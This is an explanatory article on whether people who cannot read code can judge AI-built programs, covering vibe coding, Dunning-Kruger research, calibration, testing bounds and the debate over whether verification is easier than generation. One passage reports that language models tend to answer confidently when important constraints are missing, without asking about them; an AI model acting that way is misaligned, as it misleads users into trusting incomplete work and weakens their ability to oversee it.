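# Self-assessment gaps in software engineering: why people who cannot judge code may feel that a tool has solved the task

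## What it means to judge a program

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of their own knowledge, skill or work. In software engineering, the work of designing, writing and maintaining computer programs, it includes deciding whether a program is finished and whether one would notice if it were not. More people now make these decisions because AI tools can write programs from a description in everyday language. Someone who cannot read code can get a program, try it out and conclude, sometimes wrongly, that it does what they need. One proposed explanation is that judging a solution takes the same skill as producing one, so people who lack the skill cannot see what is missing. Psychologists dispute this explanation, which comes from research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did.

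### The code and the running program

Source code is the text of a program: instructions in a programming language such as Python or JavaScript, which a computer then carries out. The person who uses the program normally sees none of this text. They see the running program, meaning the buttons, forms and answers on a screen. Take a swimming pool that sells tickets online and charges £4 to children under 16 and £7 to everyone else. In Python the pricing rule could be a single line:

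`price = 4 if age < 16 else 7`

A customer types in an age and sees a price. If the programmer had typed `<=` (at most) instead of `<` (less than), the page would look the same and give the right price for every age except 16, for which it would charge £4 instead of £7. Someone reading the code can spot this at once if they know what the two symbols mean and what the intended prices are, but someone using the page would find it only by entering 16.

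Functional correctness means the program returns the required result for every input it should handle. The version with `<=` returns the right result for every customer except sixteen-year-olds, so it is incorrect even if no sixteen-year-old ever buys a ticket.

Code quality includes security, reliability, speed and ease of later change as well as functional correctness. The ticket page is secure if an outsider cannot read customers' card numbers or lower the price. It is reliable if it keeps working when two people try to buy the last ticket in the same second, or when the payment service fails for a minute. Speed depends on how many people are using the page, so one that loads instantly on a quiet Tuesday may take half a minute on the first hot Saturday in June. Ease of later change, which programmers also call maintainability, depends on how the code is written. Raising the £7 price to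 £8 takes a moment if the price appears in one place in the code, but if it appears in fifteen, someone will sooner or later miss one. How much each quality matters depends on how the program is used. A script that one person runs once and throws away hardly needs to be easy to change.

### Specifications, tests and code review

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, which someone can check the program against. "Under-16s pay £4 and everyone else pays £7" is a specification. "Children pay less" is a poor one because it leaves open who counts as a child. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), a study of students who built small apps by describing them to an AI tool, cites NASA's systems engineering handbook, which warns against indefinite pronouns in requirements because readers may misinterpret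 them. Writing a specification takes knowledge of the job but not programming skill. The AI company Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell a coding tool exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Without a written specification, "correct" has no settled meaning, and people can only judge the program against whatever the user had in mind.

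In a test, the program is run on a chosen input, and a person or another program compares the result with the expected one. For example, a tester might enter 10 and expect £4, then enter 40 and expect £7. The faulty pricing line passes both of these tests. Only the input 16, at the boundary of the rule, exposes the fault, which is why experienced testers check boundaries. How much a set of passed tests shows therefore depends heavily on who chose the inputs, and also on someone knowing the right answers beforehand. Someone who is just trying a program out, by contrast, often has no particular result in mind and checks whether the output seems all right. Professional programmers usually write their tests as small programs so that they can rerun hundreds of them after every change.

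In code review, someone other than the writer reads the source code before it goes into use, looking for faults and for passages that will be hard to change later. When the program already exists, the reviewer usually reads a "diff", which shows the lines that the latest change added or removed. Review can find faults that ordinary use would rarely reveal, such as a ticket page that takes the price from the customer's computer, where the customer could change it. Reviewers must be able to read code, and they still miss some faults.

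### Vibe coding

Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI tool and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. The tool runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including program code. Once the tool has written the code, the person runs the program, asks for changes, and repeats this until they are satisfied.

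Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described it as a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the tool proposed and no longer read the diffs. He gave error messages back to the tool without comment, and if a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He called this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, similarly reserves the method for disposable software used by its author or by a small group that understands the risks. It identifies correctness, security and maintainability as the weak points, and adds that badly structured code seems to make later changes harder for an LLM as well as for a person.

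Karpathy could have read the code but chose not to. Many people who have since adopted the method cannot read it, so they must judge the program mostly by its behaviour and by what the tool reports about its own work.

The term "vibe coding" is now also used much more broadly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025, and applies it to any software development in which natural language is the main interface, however much a human reviews. *Vibe Coding* keeps the narrow sense and uses "agentic programming" for the work of programmers who let an AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite Google Cloud's documentation, which calls the narrow practice "pure" vibe coding. For their experiment, they built a platform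 that hid all the source code, so the students could steer only by what they wrote and what they saw the app do. The narrow sense is more useful for asking who can judge a program, because it separates vibe coders, who judge behaviour, from developers who review each change and so judge code.

Figures on vibe coding in 2026 often mix people who check the AI's code with people who don't. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the AI's code before using it, so they were not vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. The only people who reported never checking it were non-developers. Because the three groups were made equal in size, the survey cannot show how common each group is.

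The companies that sell the tools report larger numbers, though each has limitations. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders on its app-building platform describe their role as non-technical. They make websites, inventory systems and internal business tools. Lovable lets people build apps by chatting, so it would probably attract such users, and someone in a non-technical role may still know some programming. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers among individual users of Codex, its coding agent, grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, but not all of them use it to write software. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its tool Claude Code and could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of them. Software and data jobs were still the largest group, and management, sales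 and legal work grew fastest outside that group. Of the 144 sources in the literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), 78% describe vibe coding for novices or non-programmers and 53% for experts, and some describe both.

### Three judgements about one website

In an invented example, the secretary of a sports club, who cannot program, asks an AI tool for a membership website. The site should let new members join through a form, let existing members log in and correct their address, and list who has paid this year's fee. When the tool has produced the site, the secretary tries it about twenty times, signing up as a few made-up members, logging in, changing an address and ticking off a payment. Each time the site does what he expects. He puts it online and tells the committee that it went well, but the site has defects that his twenty tries did not reveal.

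People do build things like this. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a non-programmer who made an app in Romanian for managing school trips. She was more careful than the invented secretary. She had taken an online course in Google's AI tools, and she wrote a specification first, tested the app and got its bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she still ended up with the app. This is a single case, and the paper's first author is the person who had developed her apps until then.

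The secretary's "it went well" could mean several things, one of which is that the program is good. That is a claim about the website, and it is true or false regardless of how the secretary feels. Settling it takes a specification, tests and a review of the code.

It could also mean "I am able to tell whether it is good". This is a claim about the secretary's evaluation skill, the ability to tell a good solution from a bad one, and examining this one website cannot settle it. Testing the claim would require showing him several websites, some sound and some faulty, and counting how many of the faulty ones he accepts.

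Or he may mean "I did well with this tool", in that he asked for the right things, noticed what needed changing and got a decent result from the evening's work. Checking this requires a score for his performance and his own guess at that score.

Psychologists use the word metacognition for judgement about one's own knowledge, performance or judgement. The secretary's views of his evaluation skill and of how he did are metacognition, but his view of the website is not. Being right about one of these does not make him right about the others. If the site was fine but he could not have told if it weren't, he was right by luck. He might say, accurately, that he has no idea whether the site is any good, and put it online anyway because the club needs one. Or he might have used the tool well and still received a faulty site because the tool made a mistake he could not see.

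A study can easily measure one of these and report another. Anthropic, for instance, requires hard evidence to count a session as a verified success, but it accepts the user's explicit confirmation as well as passed tests and saved code. The company notes that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. To that extent, the success rate also measures how often people were pleased. Similarly, the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns how people rate their own performance, so applying it to the secretary's false belief that a website works requires a further argument.

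### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose someone is 80% sure that each of ten programs works. If eight work, this person is well calibrated. If only five do, they are overconfident. Calibration describes a series of judgements, so a single judgement is weak evidence of it. If the secretary had been 95% sure that his website worked, a fault in it would not prove him badly calibrated, since a well-calibrated person who is 95% sure is still wrong one time in twenty.

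Good calibration also differs from skill. If half the programs in a set are faulty, someone who gives every program a 50% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated, but their answers do not help find the faulty ones.

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) separate in *The trouble with overconfidence*:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did: a person believes that they got 9 answers out of 10 right and got 6.
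- Overplacement is rating oneself too high against other people: a person believes that they came 5th in a group of 50 and came 30th.
- Overprecision is being too certain: for each of ten questions a person gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and only five of the ranges do.

Someone can make one of these errors without the others, and even err in opposite directions at once. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance yet wrongly believe that they did worse than others. Both errors reverse on easy tasks. Excessive certainty was the most persistent of the three errors. If the pattern for difficult tasks carries over to work with AI coding tools, the secretary could believe that his site works better than it does while also believing that any other club's secretary would have managed better, so his modesty would not be evidence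 that he has judged the website correctly.

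## The argument that judging a solution takes the skill to produce one

### Telling a doctor from an impostor

The secretary's difficulty is much older than software. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Critias has defined temperance as knowledge about knowledge: the temperate person knows what he knows and what he does not, and can examine other people's claims to knowledge too. Socrates doubts that such a general ability could expose a false doctor. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor must look at cases of health and disease and ask whether what the doctor says is true and what he does is right. Nobody could assess either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can expose a false doctor, and that in general craftsmen can judge only those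 who share their craft.

Socrates also explains why the missing ability would be worth having. People who had it would attempt only what they understood and leave the rest to someone who knew. The secretary would put his website online if he could vouch for it, and otherwise would call a programmer.

Socrates considers judging a doctor by his words and treatments, but not by counting how many of his patients recover, which takes more patience than medical knowledge. The equivalent in software is to use the program and see what happens. His argument also doesn't show that people without medical knowledge will believe an impostor, since they might equally distrust all doctors.

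### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, used a similar idea to explain why people overrate themselves. They argued that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence in it, one's own or anyone else's. People who lack those skills suffer a "dual burden": they make mistakes, and for the same reason they fail to notice them. Kruger and Dunning use grammar as an example. A writer who doesn't know that a verb must agree with its subject will write sentences in which it does not, and won't see the error when rereading them. By "incompetent" they meant less competent than one's peers at a particular task, not less intelligent in general.

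They ran four studies with Cornell undergraduates. In each one the students took a test and then estimated their ability as a percentile, where 50 means exactly average and 99 means the very top. In all but the humour study they also guessed how many questions they had got right. These are the averages for the quarter of students who did worst:

| Task | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Own estimate of ability | Guessed score | Actual score |
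|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 30 jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| 20 logic questions from a law school admission guide | 45 | 12th | 68th | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| 20 grammar questions | 84 | 10th | 67th | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 55th | 5.5 | 0.3 |

The humour test measured how closely students' ratings of jokes matched those of seven professional comedians. In every study, the lowest-scoring quarter thought they were about average or better, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated their rank. Psychologists still dispute how much of this pattern reflects a lack of insight and how much is a statistical artefact of comparing people's scores with their own estimates of them.

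The students in these studies rated jokes, decided whether an underlined phrase was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it, and picked cards. They did not write jokes or compose sentences. Because the tasks already required telling better answers from worse ones, it is not surprising that students who did them badly were also bad at checking their own work. Writing a program from an empty file takes much more than choosing between answers, so the kind of task matters as much as the numbers when applying these results to code.

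### Grading other people's answers, and learning the rule

Two of the studies had a further stage that bears directly on judging. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the weakest quarter of students (17) and the strongest (19). Each student received five tests completed by other students, with the same average and spread of scores as the whole class, and estimated how many of the 20 questions each person had got right. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the strong students' by a little under 2. The correlation between estimated and real scores, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students were worse judges, but they could partly tell good tests from bad ones. The paper doesn't report whether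 their estimates were too generous or too harsh.

The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. Dunning (2011) reports in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, a later review of the research, that the strongest quarter raised their estimated rank on the test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true rank at the 89th. The weakest quarter, whose true rank was the 10th percentile, raised their estimate from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance. They had just seen five other people's answers, many of them better than their own, but had learned nothing from them about their own performance.

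Kruger and Dunning could go further with the card puzzles because they could teach the skill. In a typical puzzle, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over A and 4, since an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. Turning over the 7 is useless, because the rule allows anything behind an odd number. After the students had attempted ten such puzzles, a randomly chosen half worked through a ten-minute training packet on testing rules like this, while the other half did an unrelated task. Then all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

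In the weakest quarter, students with the training accurately marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for students without it. The trained students lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

This is the best evidence for the dual burden in the 1999 paper, because students were randomly assigned to the training and the answers under review stayed the same. Nearly all of these students' answers were wrong, so an untrained student who misjudged six or seven of them must mostly have accepted wrong answers as correct. This implies a false acceptance rate, the share of faulty outputs that a judge accepts as correct, of roughly two thirds. However, Kruger and Dunning did not set new puzzles after the training, so they measured an improvement in checking and only inferred one in solving. The result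 fits the view that judging takes the skill of solving, but it fits equally well with the view that ten minutes of instruction in what to check can be enough.

### The argument applied to code

Applied to the secretary's website, the argument runs like this:

1. The secretary cannot write a membership website.
2. Nobody can tell a sound website from a faulty one without the skill to write one.
3. So the secretary cannot tell whether his website is sound.
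4. People who cannot tell whether something is sound tend to believe that it is.
5. So if the website is faulty, the secretary will tend to believe that it is sound.

Line 3 follows from 1 and 2, and line 5 from 3 and 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 4 to examine.

Premise 1, that he cannot write the website, is true, but it puts him outside the range of people Kruger and Dunning mostly studied. Their weakest grammar students still got 9 questions out of 20 right. Kruger and Dunning say that people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to come up with an answer that seems plausible to them. Most people are well aware that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, and many may be similarly aware that they cannot program. Dunning describes an experiment in which students took the same ten reasoning questions under different labels. Those who believed the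 test measured computer programming ranked themselves 12 percentile points lower than those who believed it measured abstract reasoning, although both groups scored the same.

The secretary can be modest about programming and still feel able to say whether a program works. If the committee asked him to write Python, he would say that he can't, but it asks him whether the website works, and he has used websites for years. Dunning's example of people who know enough to go wrong is the home-repair enthusiast who rewires the house after watching a neighbour do it once.

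### Making and judging can come apart

Premise 2, that judging takes the skill of making, is false as a general rule. An editor may judge novels well without being able to write one. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge such exceptions, including basketball coaches who could never dunk a ball and art appraisers who value fine calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it. They explain that these activities require physical skill as well as knowledge, whereas grammar and logic require only knowledge. By that distinction, programming belongs with grammar because it takes little physical skill.

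This explanation doesn't fit the editor, though. A steadier hand would not make an editor a novelist, because the editor lacks invention and perhaps the stamina to write four hundred pages. Building software also takes abilities that judging it may not, such as designing it and remembering the exact commands. Someone without these abilities can still recognise that strangers should not be able to open the list of members.

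Conversely, a programmer may write code well but review it badly. Reviewers have to work out what somebody else intended and stay attentive through hundreds of lines that they would have written differently. This is consistent with premise 2, which requires only that a good judge be able to produce a solution. But it means that being able to produce a solution is not enough to judge one well, so the argument gives no reason to think that experts judge code reliably.

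The ability to evaluate work also varies with the kind of fault. In a study by Watts, Rush and Wright (2009) that Dunning describes, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording of themselves alongside an instructor. Of the errors that the instructors saw, the students caught 92% of those involving gloves but only 15% of those involving swabs. Similarly, the secretary might be excellent at judging whether the membership form asks the right questions but very bad at judging whether the site keeps the answers private. Premise 2 would therefore have to be weakened considerably, to the claim that recognising a given kind of fault takes particular knowledge, much but not all of which programmers also use to avoid the fault.

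McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, studied why people who are bad at a task are often bad at judging their own answers. They had 151 students and graduates solve 90 puzzles each by choosing which of two shapes completed a pattern, and rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each choice. Poor solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the researchers also estimated how much information each person had to go on, and relative to that, poor solvers judged their answers as well as good solvers did. On this account, weak judges lack information, and their powers of judgement are sound. That is somewhat encouraging for software, because the puzzles came with no feedback, whereas the secretary can run his website and learn something from each run that he didn't know when he asked for it.

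### Why a poor judge would say yes

The argument depends most on premise 4, that people who cannot tell tend to believe that all is well, but this premise has the least support. Someone who cannot tell a sound website from a faulty one might reject both, guess, or admit to having no idea. McIntosh and colleagues point out that people who are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones are as bad at recognizing success as they are at recognizing failure. Their poor solvers were less confident than the good ones, even after an adjustment for how often they were right. But the same data showed the familiar pattern when participants estimated their overall results, with weaker solvers giving higher estimates relative to their actual results.

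Kruger and Dunning also assume that people usually choose the option that seems most reasonable to them. If a student answers twenty questions this way and cannot see which answers are wrong, all twenty will look right. Dunning later conceded that an inability to see errors is only a "negative" account, and that psychologists still have to explain where the confidence comes from. A reanalysis of the card puzzles gives part of an explanation. Of the students who each approached all ten puzzles in exactly the same way, 28 got every one right and 8 got every one wrong. On average, the first group believed they had solved 8.9 puzzles and the second group believed they had solved 8.3. People who follow a rule consistently seem to feel about equally confident whether or not the rule is correct.

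All of this concerns people's own answers, but the secretary did not write any of his website's code. When people judge somebody else's work, the error can go the other way. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview, Dunning described experiments in which people estimated how many of 20 logic questions other students had answered correctly. They recognised a student who had got 4 right, but they credited a student with a perfect score with only 12 or 13, because they took any answer that differed from their own to be wrong. Offers of up to $50 for an accurate estimate made no difference. The secretary probably doesn't underrate good websites in this way, since he has no code of his own in mind to compare with the tool's, so neither this explanation nor the one about people's own answers applies to him as it stands.

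The way people use these tools may reintroduce something like Kruger and Dunning's extra assumption. The secretary stops asking for corrections when he sees nothing else wrong. The final version has therefore passed every check he thought of making, much as the student's answers all looked right to the student. Any remaining faults are ones he did not see. This would happen even to a modest secretary.

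A person who cannot judge code also cannot sense how many faults remain in it. Dunning reports an experiment he ran with Deanna Caputo, in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies. The researchers had planted more flaws in some versions than in others. The number of flaws the students missed had no bearing on how well they thought they had done, although they lowered their opinion of their skills once the researchers told them what they had missed. The students had training in the subject and were judging other people's work.

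Even so, the secretary could conclude only "I can't find anything wrong", which is a weaker claim than "it works". Whether people go on to conclude that it works depends largely on what they see on the screen and what the tool reports.

### Accepting code without having to understand it

Software engineers have begun to apply the argument to their own work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) compares changing unfamiliar code by hand with reviewing a change that an AI tool wrote. A programmer working by hand must first understand the code, because otherwise the change will most likely not work. Spinellis calls this a "control gate" built into the human way of working, and it tests the programmer's understanding even though nobody designed it to.

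The reviewer of an AI-written change does not have to demonstrate an understanding of it. By the time the reviewer sees the change, it has typically passed continuous integration, a system that automatically builds the program and runs its tests after every change, so it works at least as far as those tests can show. The reviewer can approve it after understanding it fully, half understanding it, or merely believing that it makes sense, and the process does not distinguish these cases. The only safeguard left is metacognition, the reviewer's own estimate of how well they have understood the change.

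Spinellis gives two psychological reasons to distrust that estimate. One is the Dunning-Kruger effect, from which he infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI code. The other is the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Researchers first showed it with everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Dunning cites the same research and adds that people back down from claiming to understand a device once they try to explain it. Writing code by hand is rather like having to give that explanation, because a programmer with only a vague idea of how a payment gets recorded cannot write a program that records payments.

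Spinellis's essay is an argument, with no measurements of reviewers. The inference about junior programmers has the same weaknesses as premises 2 and 4, since it assumes that less skilled reviewers cannot tell good code from bad and that they will err on the side of approval. It may well be true, but the 1999 studies don't establish it. His point about the gate is stronger because it doesn't depend on the Dunning-Kruger effect. A busy senior engineer with the skill to understand a change can still approve it without realizing that they haven't understood it.

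The gate was never very strict. Programmers have always been able to try things until something worked, and the bugs in hand-written software show that a person can get code running while misunderstanding part of it. But the gate did ensure that somebody had understood a fair amount. Before AI tools could write programs, the secretary could hardly have produced a membership website by himself without learning how one works, so he would probably have looked for a programmer. He would have had no good way to examine the programmer's skill, which is the difficulty Socrates describes, but the programmer would at least have had to understand the site well enough to build it. The secretary's AI-built site can now go online without anyone having understood it.

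## When checking is easier than making, and when it is not

You can check that a sudoku was solved correctly without understanding how someone solved it. If software is like that, premise 2, that judging something takes the skill to make it, is wrong in the very cases where people use AI tools. In that case, it may not matter much that nobody understood the secretary's website.

### Sudoku and the class NP

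Solving a sudoku means filling in a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but a child who has never solved one could check a finished grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Another of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, whose code takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly verify that the site is working properly.

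Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and NP. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Does this sudoku grid have a solution?", asked about grids of any size, is in NP because the completed grid is the proof. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, and therefore that finding an answer can take vastly more work than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

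The definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". Completing a grid proves that it has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a grid has none. Similarly, entering 16 and seeing the ticket page charge £4 proves that the page has a fault, but proving that it has no faults requires checking every age and, for a larger program, every combination of things that people might do with it. Wei's layperson can quickly confirm that Instagram shows photographs, but not that it never shows a private one to a stranger.

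### The user as judge

In *A Treatise on Government*, Aristotle considers the claim that only a physician can judge a physician, and replies that in some crafts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. He says the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook does.

The look of a web page is easier to check than to make. If the secretary asked for the club's colours and a form that the older members can read without their glasses, he can see whether he got them. A programmer who had never met the members would have to ask him. Thorgeirsson and colleagues say that users can often evaluate the behaviour and design of graphical applications in general easily, even when producing them by hand would be slow or difficult.

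The objection goes further for small personal programs. Suppose someone has an AI tool make a timer for their own piano practice, and it does what they want. They wrote the specification, if only in their head, so their satisfaction is both evidence that the timer meets it and a large part of what "solved" means here. The code may be ugly, but if nobody else will ever use or change it, it's hard to say what this person has failed to notice. Similarly, the school-trips app in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* was meant for a problem that its maker and her colleagues had at work, and they can judge better than a programmer whether the problem has gone away.

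*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extends the case to organisations. A company that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files could replace it with a tool that does just those jobs. The company may already understand the task, own the data and know how to check an answer. The paper also describes a physicist who, while supervising an AI coding agent, spotted an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A programmer who knew no physics would probably have missed it.

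Organisations seem to be acting on this. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The answers don't show whether the resulting tools are reliable. Malo and colleagues count verification and the expected cost of failures among the costs of building software, along with writing it.

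The user has less authority to judge whether a program is good enough once other people depend on it. The secretary can accept the membership form on the club's behalf, but not on behalf of a member whose home address the site exposes.

### Requirements that nobody states

The rules of sudoku fit into one sentence, and everyone who checks a grid knows them. Someone who did not know the rule about boxes could check every row and column correctly and still accept a grid that is not a solution.

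The secretary may be missing a rule in this way. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) traces some vulnerabilities in such programs to security requirements that neither the user nor the AI tool recognised. The user doesn't state the requirement, and the tool doesn't infer it from the context. The requirement often has no visible effect, so using the program doesn't bring it to mind either. A hired programmer might have asked who should be able to see the members' addresses. According to *Is Vibe Coding the Future* (2026), language models tend to answer confidently when important constraints are missing, rather than ask about them.

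A general distrust of AI code doesn't solve this. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed vibe coders and found that non-developers, novices and professionals were all broadly aware of the risks, but that their ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience. They call this a "perception-action gap". The secretary could be sure that his list of requirements is incomplete and still not know what to add.

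Test scores can have the same gap. Malo and colleagues report that selected recent AI models scored between 86% and 92% on Vibe Code Bench, which has models build web applications from short descriptions and then tests each application's functions through its user interface. These scores don't measure security or whether the applications keep working over time.

Wei acknowledges that checking is not always easier than making. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The secretary's website is a little like the diet, since he may not learn until January whether it carries unpaid fees into the new year. Wei adds that an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of test cases for a program can make checking easier, but someone has to know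 enough to prepare them.

### What twenty successful tries can show

Even for the requirements that the secretary does know about, there is a limit to what twenty successful tries can tell him, and it's possible to calculate it. Suppose each use of the site fails with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tries all succeed is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

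(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 tries, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, which gives a bound of 13.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answers with less effort.

| Successful tries, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound means that a site with a failure rate above 14% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all twenty of the secretary's tries. His site's actual failure rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a site that failed once in fifty uses would also pass all twenty tries about two times in three, and if 400 members then used it once each, around eight of them would run into the fault.

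Engineers use this calculation for systems where a failure would be very serious. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The testers needed 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure to be 99% confident that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies.

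The calculation only works under certain conditions, which *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) takes from an international safety standard. There must be more than 100 tests, they must be independent and match real use in kind and proportion, and the testers must be able to detect any failure that occurs. Detection is relatively easy with a reactor, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. The secretary, however, might well not notice that the site had accepted a new address but saved it under the wrong member.

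The bound depends heavily on how well the tests match real use. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of situation, which gives a 95% bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. Only six of those tests cover the rarest kind, because the testers expect it to make up 0.2% of real use. If it turns out to make up 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, forty times higher, although neither the software nor its test results have changed. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind beforehand would have kept the increase to a little over twofold.

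The secretary's position is worse if he never tested some kinds of visit. Suppose a tenth of real visits come from members renewing a lapsed membership, and he tested only new and current members. All twenty of his tests could succeed even if renewal fails every time, which alone would make 10% of real visits fail.

He also has to decide what to do when a try fails. Littlewood and Wright show that fixing the fault and then counting again from zero can be too lenient, since an early failure is itself evidence of poor software. They also point out that any program would eventually pass if testers kept repeating the same test, even if nobody fixed anything. Under the rule they propose, reactor software that fails on its 1,000th simulated emergency must get through 5,635 more without failing, which is more than the original test required. By a similar calculation, if one of the secretary's tries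 had failed, he would need 33 tries in all, instead of 20, to claim the same bound of 14%. Even that assumes the repair broke nothing else, which he can't take for granted when an AI tool has rewritten part of the site.

These numbers don't apply to an attacker, because the bound assumes tries drawn at random from ordinary use and an attacker chooses what to try. Suppose the site shows the full list of members to anyone who types a particular address into their browser. Ordinary visitors might do this less than once in a million visits, so the failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero, and someone who made 300 successful tries would be right to conclude that it is low. An attacker who discovers the address can use it every time. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, all of the use has moved to an untested kind of situation, where the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

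### Wentworth's argument and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking is easier than making in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP, which is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. These problems therefore support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than making among problems where checking is easy.

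His counterexample concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. It's easy to make a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no single procedure can correctly check, for every program, whether it will halt.

Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair because the maker can choose an easy program, while the checker has to handle any program. A customer who asked for a program that halts and received one they couldn't understand could send it back and ask for one that obviously halts, such as one without loops. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that checking it requires a precise instrument, the customer can ask for a taller one.

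Another reply was that the checker in an NP problem receives a proof, whereas Wentworth's checker receives only a program. One commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a semiprime is very hard for someone who sees only the number. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what the maker supplies.

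These are good replies for a customer who can read code. They help the secretary less, because to send back whatever is hard to check, he would have to tell clear code from unclear code, and all of it is unclear to him. He could ask the tool to explain the code, but then he would have to judge the explanation.

A commenter defending the post argued that checking is hard when a program must work for every possible input, especially if someone is trying to defeat the check. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every problem. The response was that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching problems, and that people can easily verify a vulnerability once someone has pointed it out, if necessary by carrying out the attack. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan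 Leike likewise says that if a second language model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it's real is much easier than finding it would have been. But, as another commenter objected, fixing one reported problem after another doesn't establish that none are left.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He attributes to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, the view that verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, which would let people safely delegate most kinds of work. Wentworth disagrees, pointing to ordinary goods around his house that may have flaws their buyers never noticed. Critics answered that he had changed the question from whether checking is *easier* than making to whether it is *easy*. A refrigerator may have a flaw its owner has missed, but finding that flaw would still take less work than building a better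 refrigerator.
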